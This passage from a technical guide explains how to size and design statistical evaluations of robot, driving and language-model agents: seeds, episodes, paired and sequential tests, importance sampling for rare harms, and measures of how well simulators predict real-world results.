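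The calculation is short. Suppose a researcher trains n agents with each of two methods, and that agents trained by the same method have scores with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the usual 5% level, the test finds a difference if the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true gain δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives the number of seeds per method, or per "arm" of the experiment:

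n = 2(z_α + z_β)²σ²/δ²

Here z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84. With a standard deviation of 5 points between agents:

| True gain in points | Training seeds per method |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 16 |
| 2 | about 100 |
| 1 | about 390 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of seeds needed. The formula slightly underestimates this number when n is small, because it treats σ as known. A standard t-test, which estimates σ from the same runs, needs 17 seeds for the 5-point gain instead of 16.

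Training driving agents with this many seeds takes a lot of compute. The main agent in *LEAD* took about a week to train on four GPUs. On the same hardware, 16 seeds for each of two methods would take about 32 weeks, and 100 seeds for each would take nearly four years.

Running each trained agent more than once can make the comparison cheaper. If T is the variance between trained agents and E is the variance between runs of one agent, then an agent's average over k runs has variance

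σ² = T + E/k

Suppose the standard deviations are 4 points between agents and 6 between runs of the same agent. With one run per agent, σ is √(16 + 36), or 7.2, and detecting a 5-point gain takes 33 agents per method. With four runs per agent, σ is √(16 + 9), or 5, and 16 agents per method are enough. This takes about twice as much testing but half as much training. Extra runs can't replace training seeds altogether, because σ never falls below 4, however many runs each agent gets.

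Most recent papers that use several seeds use three to five. *LEAD* uses three. *MOVER* uses three for its closed-loop comparison and tests every method under the same simulator conditions. It trained its open-loop models only once and cautions against interpreting differences of a few millimetres between them. *PAVE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies with five seeds for simulation and three for a physical robot, with 100 physical trials per seed and task. If σ is 5, the formula gives about 11 points as the smallest gain that three seeds per method can reliably detect.

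The results on the physical robot show what this means in practice:

| Task | Comparison method | New method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organising objects | 80.0% ± 1.0 | 85.7% ± 3.5 | 5.7 points |
| Pouring | 84.7% ± 1.5 | 92.0% ± 2.0 | 7.3 points |

With three seeds per method, the pouring gain is statistically significant in a t-test, but the organising gain is not. The ± figures are also rough. If scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from three seeds has a 95% interval from about half to six times the estimate, so the true value behind the "1.0" could easily be 4. A standard deviation of 4 is also roughly what chance alone would produce in 100 independent trials with an 80% success rate.

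### Repeated runs of language-model agents

Most variance studies of language-model agents repeat runs of a finished model, so they don't capture variation from the training seed. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic checks. They ran each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Depending on the setup, the highest and lowest of the ten success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

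Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove this variation. The computers that run a model may do its calculations in a different order each time, which changes the rounding and occasionally the most probable next word. In two runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then phrased its next thought and searched for the faulty code differently. One run fixed the bug and the other broke the program.

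At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, the formula requires 9 runs of each agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. All of these runs use the same 500 problems, so they can show which agent does better on that benchmark, but they don't account for how the difference might change on other problems.

An agent's overall score can also stay stable while its results on individual tasks vary between runs. In *SWE-agent* (2024), six runs of one agent had success rates between 17.3% and 18.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The agent solved 32.7% of the problems at least once in the six runs, so it must have solved many of them in some runs and failed them in others. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a model scored 0.80 and 0.10 in two runs of the same expense-reimbursement task.

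For safety, this variation between attempts at the same task may matter more than the average. One of the setups tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt, but they estimate that it would solve only 15.5% five times in a row. When mistakes on a task are dangerous, a user needs to know how likely the agent is to get it right every time.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, compared run-to-run noise with the effect of deliberate changes. They gave coding agents four scientific tasks and varied the instructions, reasoning, self-checking, time limit and model. They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times on each task. On the three tasks where they could compare progress on a common scale, about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from differences between repeated runs of the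 same configuration.

That percentage depends on how different the configurations were. Some agents received no extra information, while others received a full recipe for the task. A study that compared only small changes to one agent would probably find that noise accounts for a larger share of the variation.

Running an agent only a few times per question can make it look more consistent than it is. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o 64 times on each of the hardest GAIA questions and calculated the intraclass correlation, which is higher when an agent's results on the same question agree. The estimate was 0.43 from two runs per question, 0.34 from eight and 0.30 from all 64. They recommend 8 to 16 runs per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning.

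### Common errors

One error is to report the best seed. If the scores of equally good training runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of five will be about 5.8 points above their average, and the best of ten about 7.7. A researcher who compares the best of five new agents with the average of an older method will typically find a gain of almost 6 points even if the new method is no better. A developer can train five agents and deploy the best, but should then measure that agent's performance in a fresh test.

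Another error is to treat episodes as if they were training runs. Suppose a researcher trains one agent with each of two methods and runs each agent for 1,000 independent episodes on one map. The first agent collides in 6% of episodes and the second in 4%. The difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04) and supports the claim that the second *agent* is safer on that map. But if collision rates vary between training runs of the same method with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The result is therefore very weak evidence that the second *method* is safer, and, as with a single map, running more episodes would not help.

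Fixing one seed and calling the result reproducible is also a mistake. In CARLA, the same seed may not give the same result, so Bulat and colleagues combined runs from three traffic seeds and calculated intervals that include the variation between runs. Even when a simulator repeats exactly, the result covers only one seed, and the agent might crash with another.

Fixed seeds are useful for replaying a failure or for giving two agents the same traffic. To estimate how often an agent fails, the tester should choose a list of seeds before the test, run all of them and publish every result. Results can also vary more for one agent than for another, as they did across the setups Bjarnason and colleagues tested, so a spread measured for one agent may be wrong for another.

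## Choosing the number of maps and episodes

How many maps a tester needs, and how many episodes on each, depends on how precise the result has to be, how rare the harm is and how much the maps differ. In the simplest case, with one agent on one map, the tester only has to choose the number of episodes.

### Precision

If a robot succeeds in five episodes out of ten, the simple 95% interval for its true success rate, about two standard errors either way, runs from about 20% to 80%. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) ran each policy ten times on each of 120 simulated tabletop tasks. They warn that a result for a single task is accurate only to about ±30 points near 50% success and ±19 points near 90%. For claims about single tasks, they recommend at least 100 episodes per task, which narrows these margins to about ±10 and ±6 points.

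In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) calculates how many trials each margin of error requires when the rate is 50%, the worst case. The figures use the Wilson interval, a confidence interval that stays between 0% and 100%.

| Margin | Trials |
|---|---|
| ±20 points | 21 |
| ±15 points | 39 |
| ±10 points | 93 |
| ±5 points | 381 |

Halving the margin takes roughly four times as many trials.

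A margin of error of ten percentage points may be good enough for a success rate, but it is too wide to be useful for a collision rate of 2%. Measuring that rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 episodes, and measuring it to within half a point takes about 3,000.

Many published tests are much smaller than this. Abuelsamen reviewed 113 papers on robot hands and found 39 that state how many real trials each reported rate is based on. The most common number was ten. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) looked at 13 papers on robot policies that follow written instructions. These papers typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals.

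### Comparing two agents

A comparison needs more episodes than a single rate because both measured rates are uncertain. If the agents' true failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of independent episodes per agent is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

As in the formula for training seeds, z_α is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. For a fall in the collision rate from 2% to 1%, this gives

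n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300 episodes per agent

Halving a collision rate is harder to detect the lower the rate is to begin with:

| Fall in collision rate | Episodes per agent | Expected collisions, both agents together |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | about 200 | 59 |
| 10% to 5% | about 430 | 65 |
| 2% to 1% | about 2,300 | 69 |
| 0.2% to 0.1% | about 23,500 | 70 |

The last column barely changes. To detect a halving, a tester needs to see about 60 to 70 collisions, however many episodes that takes.

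Yang and colleagues also suggest 100 episodes per task for distinguishing policies whose success rates differ by less than ten percentage points. That is too few for a single task. When success rates are near 50%, a test with 100 episodes per policy would detect a ten-point difference only about 30% of the time. The difference would have to be about 20 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

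Comparing several agents at once takes even more episodes. Four agents make six pairs, and if each pair has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is much higher than 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs. With six pairs, z_α rises to 2.64, and detecting the fall from 2% to 1% takes about 3,600 episodes per agent instead of 2,300.

### Paired tests and McNemar's test

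A tester can often reduce these numbers by giving both agents the same starting situations. Suppose agents A and B each drive the same 1,000 episodes, with these results:

| | B collides | B does not collide |
|---|---|---|
| **A collides** | 5 | 15 |
| **A does not collide** | 5 | 975 |

In 980 of the pairs, both agents had the same outcome, which says nothing about which is safer. The evidence lies in the other 20. If the agents were equally safe, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test checks whether the split is too uneven for that. With b pairs in which only A collides and c in which only B does, the test statistic is

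(b − c)² / (b + c)

The paired test statistic is (15 − 5)²/20 = 5, which is above the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the difference is significant. With so few disagreements, an exact calculation that treats each one as a fair coin toss is safer, and it gives p = 0.04. An unpaired test on the same data would compare 20 collisions in 1,000 episodes with 10 in 1,000. Its statistic is 3.4, which is below the threshold.

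The number of pairs needed depends on how often the agents disagree. If they disagree in a share d of pairs and their failure rates differ by δ, then

pairs = [z_α√d + z_β√(d − δ²)]² / δ²

For a fall from 2% to 1%, the requirement varies by a factor of three:

| Only A collides | Only B collides | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0% | about 780 |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | about 1,570 |
| 1.98% | 0.98% | about 2,320 |

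In the first row, B avoids half of A's collisions and adds none of its own. In the last row, the two agents' collisions are unrelated, as they would be if the starting situation had no effect on the outcome, so pairing gains nothing. A pilot test gives a rough value for d, which can show which case is closer.

Abuelsamen calculates that distinguishing success rates of 50% and 70% takes 57 pairs if the policies disagree 30% of the time. Each pair takes two episodes, so the total is 114, about two fifths fewer than the 186 an unpaired test needs.

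Two agents given the same seed may still face different situations. If an agent and the simulator draw from one stream of random numbers, an agent that draws an extra number also changes the traffic. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends generating outside events, such as traffic, once for each seed, replaying them for both agents, and giving each agent a separate stream for its own random choices.

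### What 50 real runs can detect

Large samples are expensive to collect on physical robots. In one of the more careful comparisons, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute tested whether a policy first trained on many tasks does better than one trained on a single task. The team used 50 real runs and 200 simulated ones for each combination of task, policy and condition.

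For the real runs, the team set up a scene, ran every policy on it in random order, and restored the scene before each run by matching the camera view to a stored image. The person running the robot did not know which policy was in control. In simulation, every policy ran on the same seeds.

Near 50% success, an unpaired test can reliably detect a difference of about 28 percentage points with 50 runs per policy, and about 14 points with 200. A paired test can detect somewhat smaller differences. On 16 simulated tasks that were part of the earlier training, the policy with broad training was significantly better on three, significantly worse on one and not significantly different on the other twelve. A ten-point difference on any of those twelve could easily have gone undetected. When the tasks were pooled, the policy with broad training was significantly better.

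According to Abuelsamen, the team warns that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise due to insufficient statistical power". The team's own sample sizes are suitable for measuring success rates, but not rare harms. In 200 episodes, an agent with a 2% collision rate would have about four collisions, and an agent with a 1% rate would have about two.

The number of runs needed grows quickly as the difference to be detected gets smaller. Arkhangelskiy's own experiment compared four policies that controlled a robot arm moving spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, with about 35 runs for each policy and object. Arkhangelskiy calculates that detecting a five-point difference in success rate takes 600 to 1,500 pairs of runs per object if two policies disagree in 10% to 25% of pairs. The formula printed with these figures, which is the same as the one above,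 gives about half as many, 310 to 780. Either range is far more than was feasible in the experiment.

Arkhangelskiy therefore compared the full distribution of the time taken to place each item, instead of the share of items placed within a time limit. This test distinguished two of the three closest pairs of policies, with 25 and 30 runs per object. Arkhangelskiy estimates that about 45 runs per object would be enough for the closest pair. The reported reduction in runs is a factor of about 30, or roughly 15 with the corrected numbers.

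However, the test that needs fewer episodes can show that two policies have different timings without showing which is better. ACT, one of the four policies, was the most likely to beat a human operator's time but ranked only third on average time, because its slow attempts were very slow. A driving test could similarly record the car's smallest distance to a pedestrian instead of only whether it hit one. Every episode would then give useful information, but an agent that keeps a larger distance on average could still collide more often.

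Extra runs also can't correct an unfair comparison. The policy GR00T completed 57.8% of its work when the camera and the destination bin were on the same side of the robot, and 35.6% when they were on opposite sides. This 22-point difference is larger than the gaps between the leading policies, so a policy that got the easier arrangement more often could look better than it is. Both experiments ran the policies in random order to guard against this.

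### Stopping early

With an ordinary significance test, it is a mistake to plan 2,300 episodes and then stop after 500 because the difference already looks clear. If two agents are equally safe and the tester checks ten times at equal intervals, stopping at the first result below p = 0.05, the chance of wrongly finding a difference is about 19%, not 5%.

A *sequential test* allows early stopping while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level. The method of Snyder and colleagues works like a series of bets. The tester starts with an evidence score of X = 1. After each pair of runs, the tester multiplies it by

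1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ is the new policy's result, r₀ is the old policy's, and both lie between 0 and 1. The stake ξ, also between 0 and 1, can change during the test but may depend only on earlier results. The tester declares the new policy better if X reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false-alarm rate.

With a stake of 0.5, for example, a pair multiplies X by 1.5 if only the new policy succeeds, halves it if only the old one does, and leaves it unchanged if they tie. Eight wins in a row for the new policy would raise X to 25.6 and end the test.

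If the new policy is no better, the bets are fair at best, so X does not grow on average. A gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching twenty dollars. The same limit applies to X however often the tester checks it.

Snyder and colleagues applied several sequential tests to the TRI LBM Team's data on five simulated tasks, with a budget of 2,000 runs, and five real ones, with a budget of 500.

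| Data | Saving with success or failure only | Saving with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 25–35% | about 70% |
| Real runs | 16–25% | about 45% |

Partial credit, such as the share of subtasks completed, saved more runs because it gives information even when both policies fail. On a simulated fruit task, ten runs per policy were enough to tell the policies apart with partial credit, while the best test that used only success or failure took 40. But on one simulated task, the policies were so similar that every method used all 200 runs per policy without separating them.

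These savings may not carry over to safety tests. Partial credit measures progress, and a robot that gets further through its task may also break more things. A safety test would need a graded measure of harm, such as the force of a collision. When collisions are rare, nearly all pairs are ties, so X barely changes.

The guarantee also requires independent trials and applies only to the environments in which they were run. Early stopping affects the reported rate because a test tends to stop when the new policy has had a lucky run. This exaggerates the difference between the policies, and an ordinary confidence interval no longer has its stated coverage. Abuelsamen recommends using a *confidence sequence* instead, which is wider but remains valid whenever the tester stops.

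### Rare harms

Some harms are so rare that no practical number of ordinary episodes would reveal them. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In the United States in 2013, there were about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning as the zero-failure bound, the distance without a death that gives 95% confidence is

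−ln(0.05) / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive the required distance, assuming no deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Showing with 80% power that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

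Simulation is faster, but 275 million miles still equals almost three billion Bench2Drive routes, and most of them would be uneventful. A tester can learn more by concentrating on the situations where accidents happen.

#### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* means running dangerous situations more often than they occur in the world, then giving each one less weight in the result. If situation x has probability p(x) in the world and the tester runs it with probability q(x), its weight is

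w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed episodes, divided by the number of episodes:

estimate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if episode i ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The method works because a situation that the tester runs fifty times too often counts for only a fiftieth as much each time.

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in 1% of drives. The agent hits the pedestrian in 10% of those drives and never collides otherwise, so its true collision rate is 0.1%. In 10,000 ordinary episodes, the tester would expect only ten collisions.

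If a pedestrian instead steps out in half of the 10,000 episodes, each of those episodes has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each of the others has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The tester would expect 500 collisions, which give the correct estimate of 500 × 0.02/10,000 = 0.1%. Its standard error is 0.004 percentage points instead of 0.032. A tester using ordinary episodes would need more than 500,000 of them to match that.

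The gain depends on guessing correctly where the collisions occur. A single collision in one of the other 5,000 episodes would have a weight of 1.98 and count as much as 99 pedestrian collisions, so one or two of them could change the estimate a great deal. If q(x) is zero for some situation, such as a cyclist running a red light, the tester never runs it and the estimate leaves out any collisions it would cause.

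Importance sampling also gives the wrong answer if the assumed probabilities are wrong. If pedestrians step out in 3% of drives, the true collision rate is 0.3%, but the tester would still report 0.1% with the same small standard error. Running more episodes would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate. Testers should therefore also report the failure rate in each kind of situation separately. A reader with better data on pedestrians could then multiply the 10% collision rate when pedestrians step out by 3% to get the correct 0.3%.

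The weights correct for the mix of situations, not for the choice of map.

### Dividing a budget between maps and episodes

A tester who wants to make a claim about new maps has to choose between running more episodes on each map and adding more maps. Suppose each map costs C to build or obtain, check and load, and each episode costs c. With n episodes on each of M maps, the total cost is M(C + nc). As shown earlier, the variance of the average failure rate is B/M + W/(Mn), where B is the variance between maps and W is the variance within them.

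For a fixed budget T, the tester can afford M = T/(C + nc) maps. Substituting this gives

variance = (C + nc)(B + W/n) / T

Larger n spreads the cost of each map over more episodes, but it leaves money for fewer maps. The variance is lowest when n² = (C/c)(W/B). In terms of the intraclass correlation r = B/(B + W), the best number of episodes per map is

n* = √((C/c) × (1 − r)/r)

If a map costs as much as 100 episodes and r is 0.1, then n* = √(100 × 9) = 30. A budget equal to the cost of 10,000 episodes buys 76 maps with 30 episodes on each. The effective sample size is 2,280/(1 + 29 × 0.1), or about 585. Other ways of spending the same budget do worse:

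| Episodes per map | Maps | Total episodes | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 474 |
| 30 | 76 | 2,280 | 585 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 459 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 9,000 | 89 |
| 9,900 | 1 | 9,900 | 10 |

The best plan uses less than a quarter as many episodes as the single-map plan, but its effective sample size for a claim about new maps is almost 60 times as large. Using 15 or 60 episodes per map instead of 30 lowers the effective sample size by only about 8%, so the exact number matters little near the optimum.

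The best number of episodes per map depends on what a map costs. If a program can generate maps almost for free, the tester should use a new map for every episode. If designers build each map by hand and it costs as much as 10,000 episodes, the formula gives 300 episodes per map. If only a dozen suitable maps exist, the tester should use them all, because the formula applies only when the tester can buy more maps.

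Tests of robots on new objects involve the same choice, with objects in place of maps. Abuelsamen calculates that a claim about new objects requires testing 93 of them to be accurate to ten points, and that 20 objects with five trials each are enough only for a first screening. Of the 40 papers in the review that state how many new objects they used, half used ten or fewer.

#### Comparing agents on shared maps

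Two agents should run on the same maps where possible, because much of the difference between maps then cancels out. In the earlier illustration, collision rates average 2% and r is 0.1. If a new agent halves the collision rate on every map, detecting this with 80% power at 30 episodes per agent per map takes about 260 maps for each agent when they run on different maps, but only about 110 in total when they share maps. At 100 episodes per agent per map, sharing reduces the total number of episodes needed by almost three quarters.

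In practice, the tester doesn't know how much the improvement will vary between maps. Krishnamachari gives a simple method for paired runs that works here if each map counts as one pair. The tester runs both agents on about ten maps, subtracts one agent's collision rate from the other's on each map, and calculates the standard deviation s of these differences. If Δ is the smallest average improvement worth detecting, the number of maps is

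M ≈ 8(s/Δ)²

For s = 5 percentage points and Δ = 2.5 points, this gives 32 maps.

### Estimating r with a pilot

A tester who wants to use the budget formula needs a value for r before the main test. A pilot with the same number of episodes, n, on each of several maps can provide one. First, calculate the variance of the maps' failure rates and multiply it by n. This is the between-map mean square, S_B. Then calculate p(1 − p) for each map, take the average and multiply it by n/(n − 1). This is the within-map mean square, S_W. The estimate is

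r = (S_B − S_W) / (S_B + (n − 1)S_W)

Subtracting S_W removes the differences that chance would produce even if all the maps were equally dangerous. In *CORAL*'s seven unseen towns, with 100 episodes in each, S_B is 0.896 and S_W is 0.094. This gives r = 0.80/10.25, which is about 0.08, the value used earlier.

The rough interval for that estimate ran from 0.03 to 0.31, but a tester can still choose a reasonable number of episodes per map. If a map uses as much of the budget as 100 episodes, the best number is 57 at the lower end of the interval and 15 at the upper end. A tester who chose 30 would lose less than 10% of the effective sample size in either case. The uncertainty matters much more for the number of maps. With 76 maps and 30 episodes on each, the effective sample size would be about 1,200 if r were 0.03 and about 230 if it were 0.31, so it is safer to set the budget using a value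 near the upper end.

The pilot should use the same measure as the main test. In Arkhangelskiy's experiment, the times a robot took to place different items in the same run had a correlation of about 0.7, but the correlation was weaker when the measure was whether it placed each item within a given time. If collisions are rare, a small pilot may not be enough. At a collision rate of 2%, ten maps with 30 episodes each would produce only about six collisions, too few to tell whether the maps differ. The estimate can even be negative, which means only that the pilot showed no sign of a difference between maps.

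The pilot should run on selection maps, not held-out ones. If developers have tuned the agent on the selection maps, it may perform more evenly there than on new ones, which would make r too low. The tester can check this after the main test by recalculating r from the held-out results, and should report the interval based on that value.

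## Testing whether the simulator predicts real outcomes

Running more maps and episodes gives a more precise estimate of what happens in the simulator, but it doesn't correct the simulator's errors. If the simulated tyres grip better than real ones, for example, they do so in every episode. Measuring the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between what happens in simulation and in the matching real situation, requires running some of the same tests in reality.

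People who call a simulator realistic may mean any of three things:

- It looks real. Its images and movements resemble recordings of the world.
- It ranks agents correctly. An agent that does better in simulation also does better in reality.
- It gives the right rate of harm. An agent that collides in 2% of simulated episodes also collides in about 2% of the matching real ones.

A simulator can have one of these properties without the others. One with crude graphics may still rank two braking systems correctly if it models the brakes accurately, while one with realistic graphics may rank them incorrectly if it gets friction wrong. A developer choosing between two versions of an agent needs only the ranking, but someone deciding whether a robot is safe enough to work near children needs the failure rate. Visual realism matters to either of them only if it makes the ranking or the failure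 rate more accurate.

### False confidence and false alarms

Suppose a tester runs a robot through 100 scenes, once each in simulation and once each in reality. It fails in ten scenes on both sides, but only four of these are the same:

| | Fails in reality | Does not fail in reality |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** | 4 | 6 |
| **Does not fail in simulation** | 6 | 84 |

The six failures that happened only in reality are cases of *false confidence*, because the robot passed a simulated test of a situation it can't handle. The six that happened only in simulation are *false alarms*. The failure rate is 10% in both simulation and reality, so comparing the rates would not show a problem. But the simulator missed 60% of the real failures, and 60% of the failures it produced were false alarms.

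Chance can also produce a table like this, so the tester should repeat each scene several times on both sides before blaming the simulator.

### Two measures of agreement

Most studies that compare simulation with reality test several agents both ways and ask whether the two sets of scores agree. The usual measure is the *sim-vs-real correlation coefficient*, which Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed for judging simulators. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation, with one data point per agent. If agent i scores Sᵢ in simulation and Rᵢ in reality, and S̄ and R̄ are the averages over all agents, then

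r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √(Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²)

A value of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.

The *mean maximum rank violation* measures how costly the ranking mistakes are. For each agent, the tester finds all the other agents that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, takes the largest real difference in score among those pairs, and then averages over the N agents:

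MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × vᵢⱼ

Here vᵢⱼ is 1 if agents i and j rank in a different order in simulation than in reality, and 0 otherwise. Swapping two agents that are almost equally good adds a small penalty, while swapping the best with the worst adds a large one.

Take four invented agents and two invented simulators:

| Agent | Real collision rate | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
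| A | 2% | 0.2% | 3% |
| B | 4% | 0.4% | 6% |
| C | 6% | 0.6% | 4% |
| D | 10% | 1.0% | 9% |
| *Correlation* | | *1.00* | *0.85* |
| *MMRV* | | *0* | *1 point* |

For simulator Y, the numerator of the correlation is the sum of products, 23, and the two sums of squares are 21 and 35, so r is 23/√735, or 0.85. Y ranks only B and C in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by two points. B and C therefore contribute 2 each and the other agents contribute 0, which gives an average of 1.

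X scores perfectly on both measures, but every rate it gives is ten times too low. Dividing all the simulated scores by ten doesn't change the correlation, and MMRV uses only the order of those scores. If agents may collide in at most 3% of episodes, all four agents pass in X, but three of them exceed the limit in reality. Y ranks the agents less accurately, but only A passes in it, which is correct. A report on a simulator should therefore give the simulated and real rates side by side, along with any correlation.

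A correlation also depends on which agents the tester includes. Suppose four agents succeed in 60%, 62%, 64% and 66% of real runs, and in 64%, 60%, 66% and 62% of simulated ones. The correlation is 0. If the tester adds a fifth agent that succeeds in 10% of both real and simulated runs, the correlation rises to 0.99, although the simulator is no better at telling the first four apart. MMRV changes less, falling from 4 points to 3.2.

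### Nine robots' brains in one room

Kadian and colleagues tested whether the results of a 2019 navigation contest, held entirely in a simulator called Habitat, would hold on a real robot. They set up a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory room with three arrangements of cardboard boxes, and scanned each arrangement to make a simulated copy. Nine agents then had to reach target points, both in the simulated copies and on a small wheeled robot in the real room. Each agent attempted five routes per arrangement, three times each, for a total of 405 simulated runs and 405 real ones. The real runs took about 40 hours and the simulated runs took less than a minute.

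With settings close to those of the contest, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. Nearly all of the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely.

One cause was how the simulator handled collisions. When a simulated agent hit a wall, it slid along it, as characters do in many video games, and agents had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The real robot stopped when it touched something, so the shortcuts failed. The sliding had created false confidence in the agents, and more realistic images would not have removed it.

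The researchers then searched for better simulator settings by turning sliding on or off and trying 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. With sliding off and no random error, the correlation rose to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from nine of 36 to five. The average path score was 0.57 on the real robot, and the simulated average moved closer to it, from 0.67 under the contest settings to 0.52 under the new ones.

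The simulator predicted real outcomes best with no movement error, although real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of the error was wrong. An inaccurate feature can evidently make a simulator less predictive, even if it sounds realistic.

The correlation of 0.844 is probably too high for new agents or new rooms. It is the best result from 22 combinations of settings, and the same nine agents in the same room were used both to choose the settings and to measure the improvement. This is the same mistake as choosing a checkpoint on the test map. There is a good physical reason to turn off sliding, so the gain from that change is likely to carry over. A cleaner test would be to tune the simulator on some agents and rooms and report the correlation for others.

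### Matching the simulation to the task

*What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations* (Silwal, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) found an even larger change in robot vision. The study compared five vision networks, which turn camera images into a form that a robot controller can use. It tested whether simulation could show which network would work best on real robots.

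The researchers first used scores from CortexBench, an existing collection of 17 simulated tasks. Across four real tasks, the correlation between these scores and real success was −0.475, so networks with higher benchmark scores tended, if anything, to do worse on the real tasks. The researchers then simulated the same four tasks, with similar objects and camera positions. They used as many training demonstrations as they had for the real robots, and tested the last checkpoint instead of picking the best. With these changes, the correlation rose to 0.895.

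This shows why it helps to match the test to the use, but the correlation of 0.895 overstates how well the simulation distinguishes better networks from worse ones. The 20 data points are combinations of five networks and four tasks, and some tasks were much easier than others in both simulation and reality. Every network reached a target position in at least 80% of runs, simulated or real, while none pushed a cube successfully in even half of them. Subtracting each task's average from the published success rates removes this effect and leaves a correlation of about 0.66, which is more relevant to someone choosing a network for one task.

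The study also compared training methods rather than individual agents. Outside navigation, the simulated controllers had learned from simulated demonstrations and the real ones from real demonstrations. When Silwal and colleagues put the controllers trained in simulation on the real robots, most of them failed. On the bottle-lifting task, the five networks had success rates between 70% and 87% in simulation and zero on the real arm. The exception was navigation, where one agent trained entirely in simulation reached its goal in nine of ten real episodes, compared with 60% in simulation. The study therefore supports using simulation to choose a vision network, but gives strong evidence against treating a simulated success rate as an estimate of the real one.

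### Scanned scenes and generated video

More recent work concerns *vision-language-action models*, robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers want to test these in many homes and workplaces, but building a simulated copy of each by hand takes too long.

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a simulated copy of a real scene from a video scan of a few minutes. Software reconstructs the scene in three dimensions, and a physics engine handles contact between objects. Each new scene takes about 20 minutes of human work. The paper compared six pairs of real and simulated scenes, running each policy 20 times in the real scene and 50 times in the simulated one. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. The scores measured progress through the task, not harm.

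By comparison, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, a popular hand-built benchmark, although their real-world performance ranged from poor to good. The scores were too close together to rank the policies.

With the scans alone, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately, so before testing, the researchers briefly trained every policy on a mixture that included about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes. To find out why the scans were not enough, they combined real and simulated parts in the same run. Giving one policy real images but simulated movement did not lower its performance, while simulated images with real movement lowered it by about 25%. So for that policy the images were the main problem, whereas for Kadian's robots it was the physics of collisions. The extra training weakens safety claims, because the policy tested in the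 simulator is not exactly the one that someone will deploy.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators using the same five policies and nine tabletop tasks. It changes the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the object to be handled, and uses 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs in total.

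| Simulator | Average correlation | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 12.8 points |
| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | 6.0 points |
| REALM | 0.79 | 3.0 points |
| REALM, after brief extra training of the policies | 0.88 | 1.5 points |

The results differed widely between conditions, which the averages don't show. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five policies matched the real one exactly when the wording changed, but had no correlation with it when the visual conditions changed. A simulator that predicts real rankings under one kind of change may therefore fail to do so under another.

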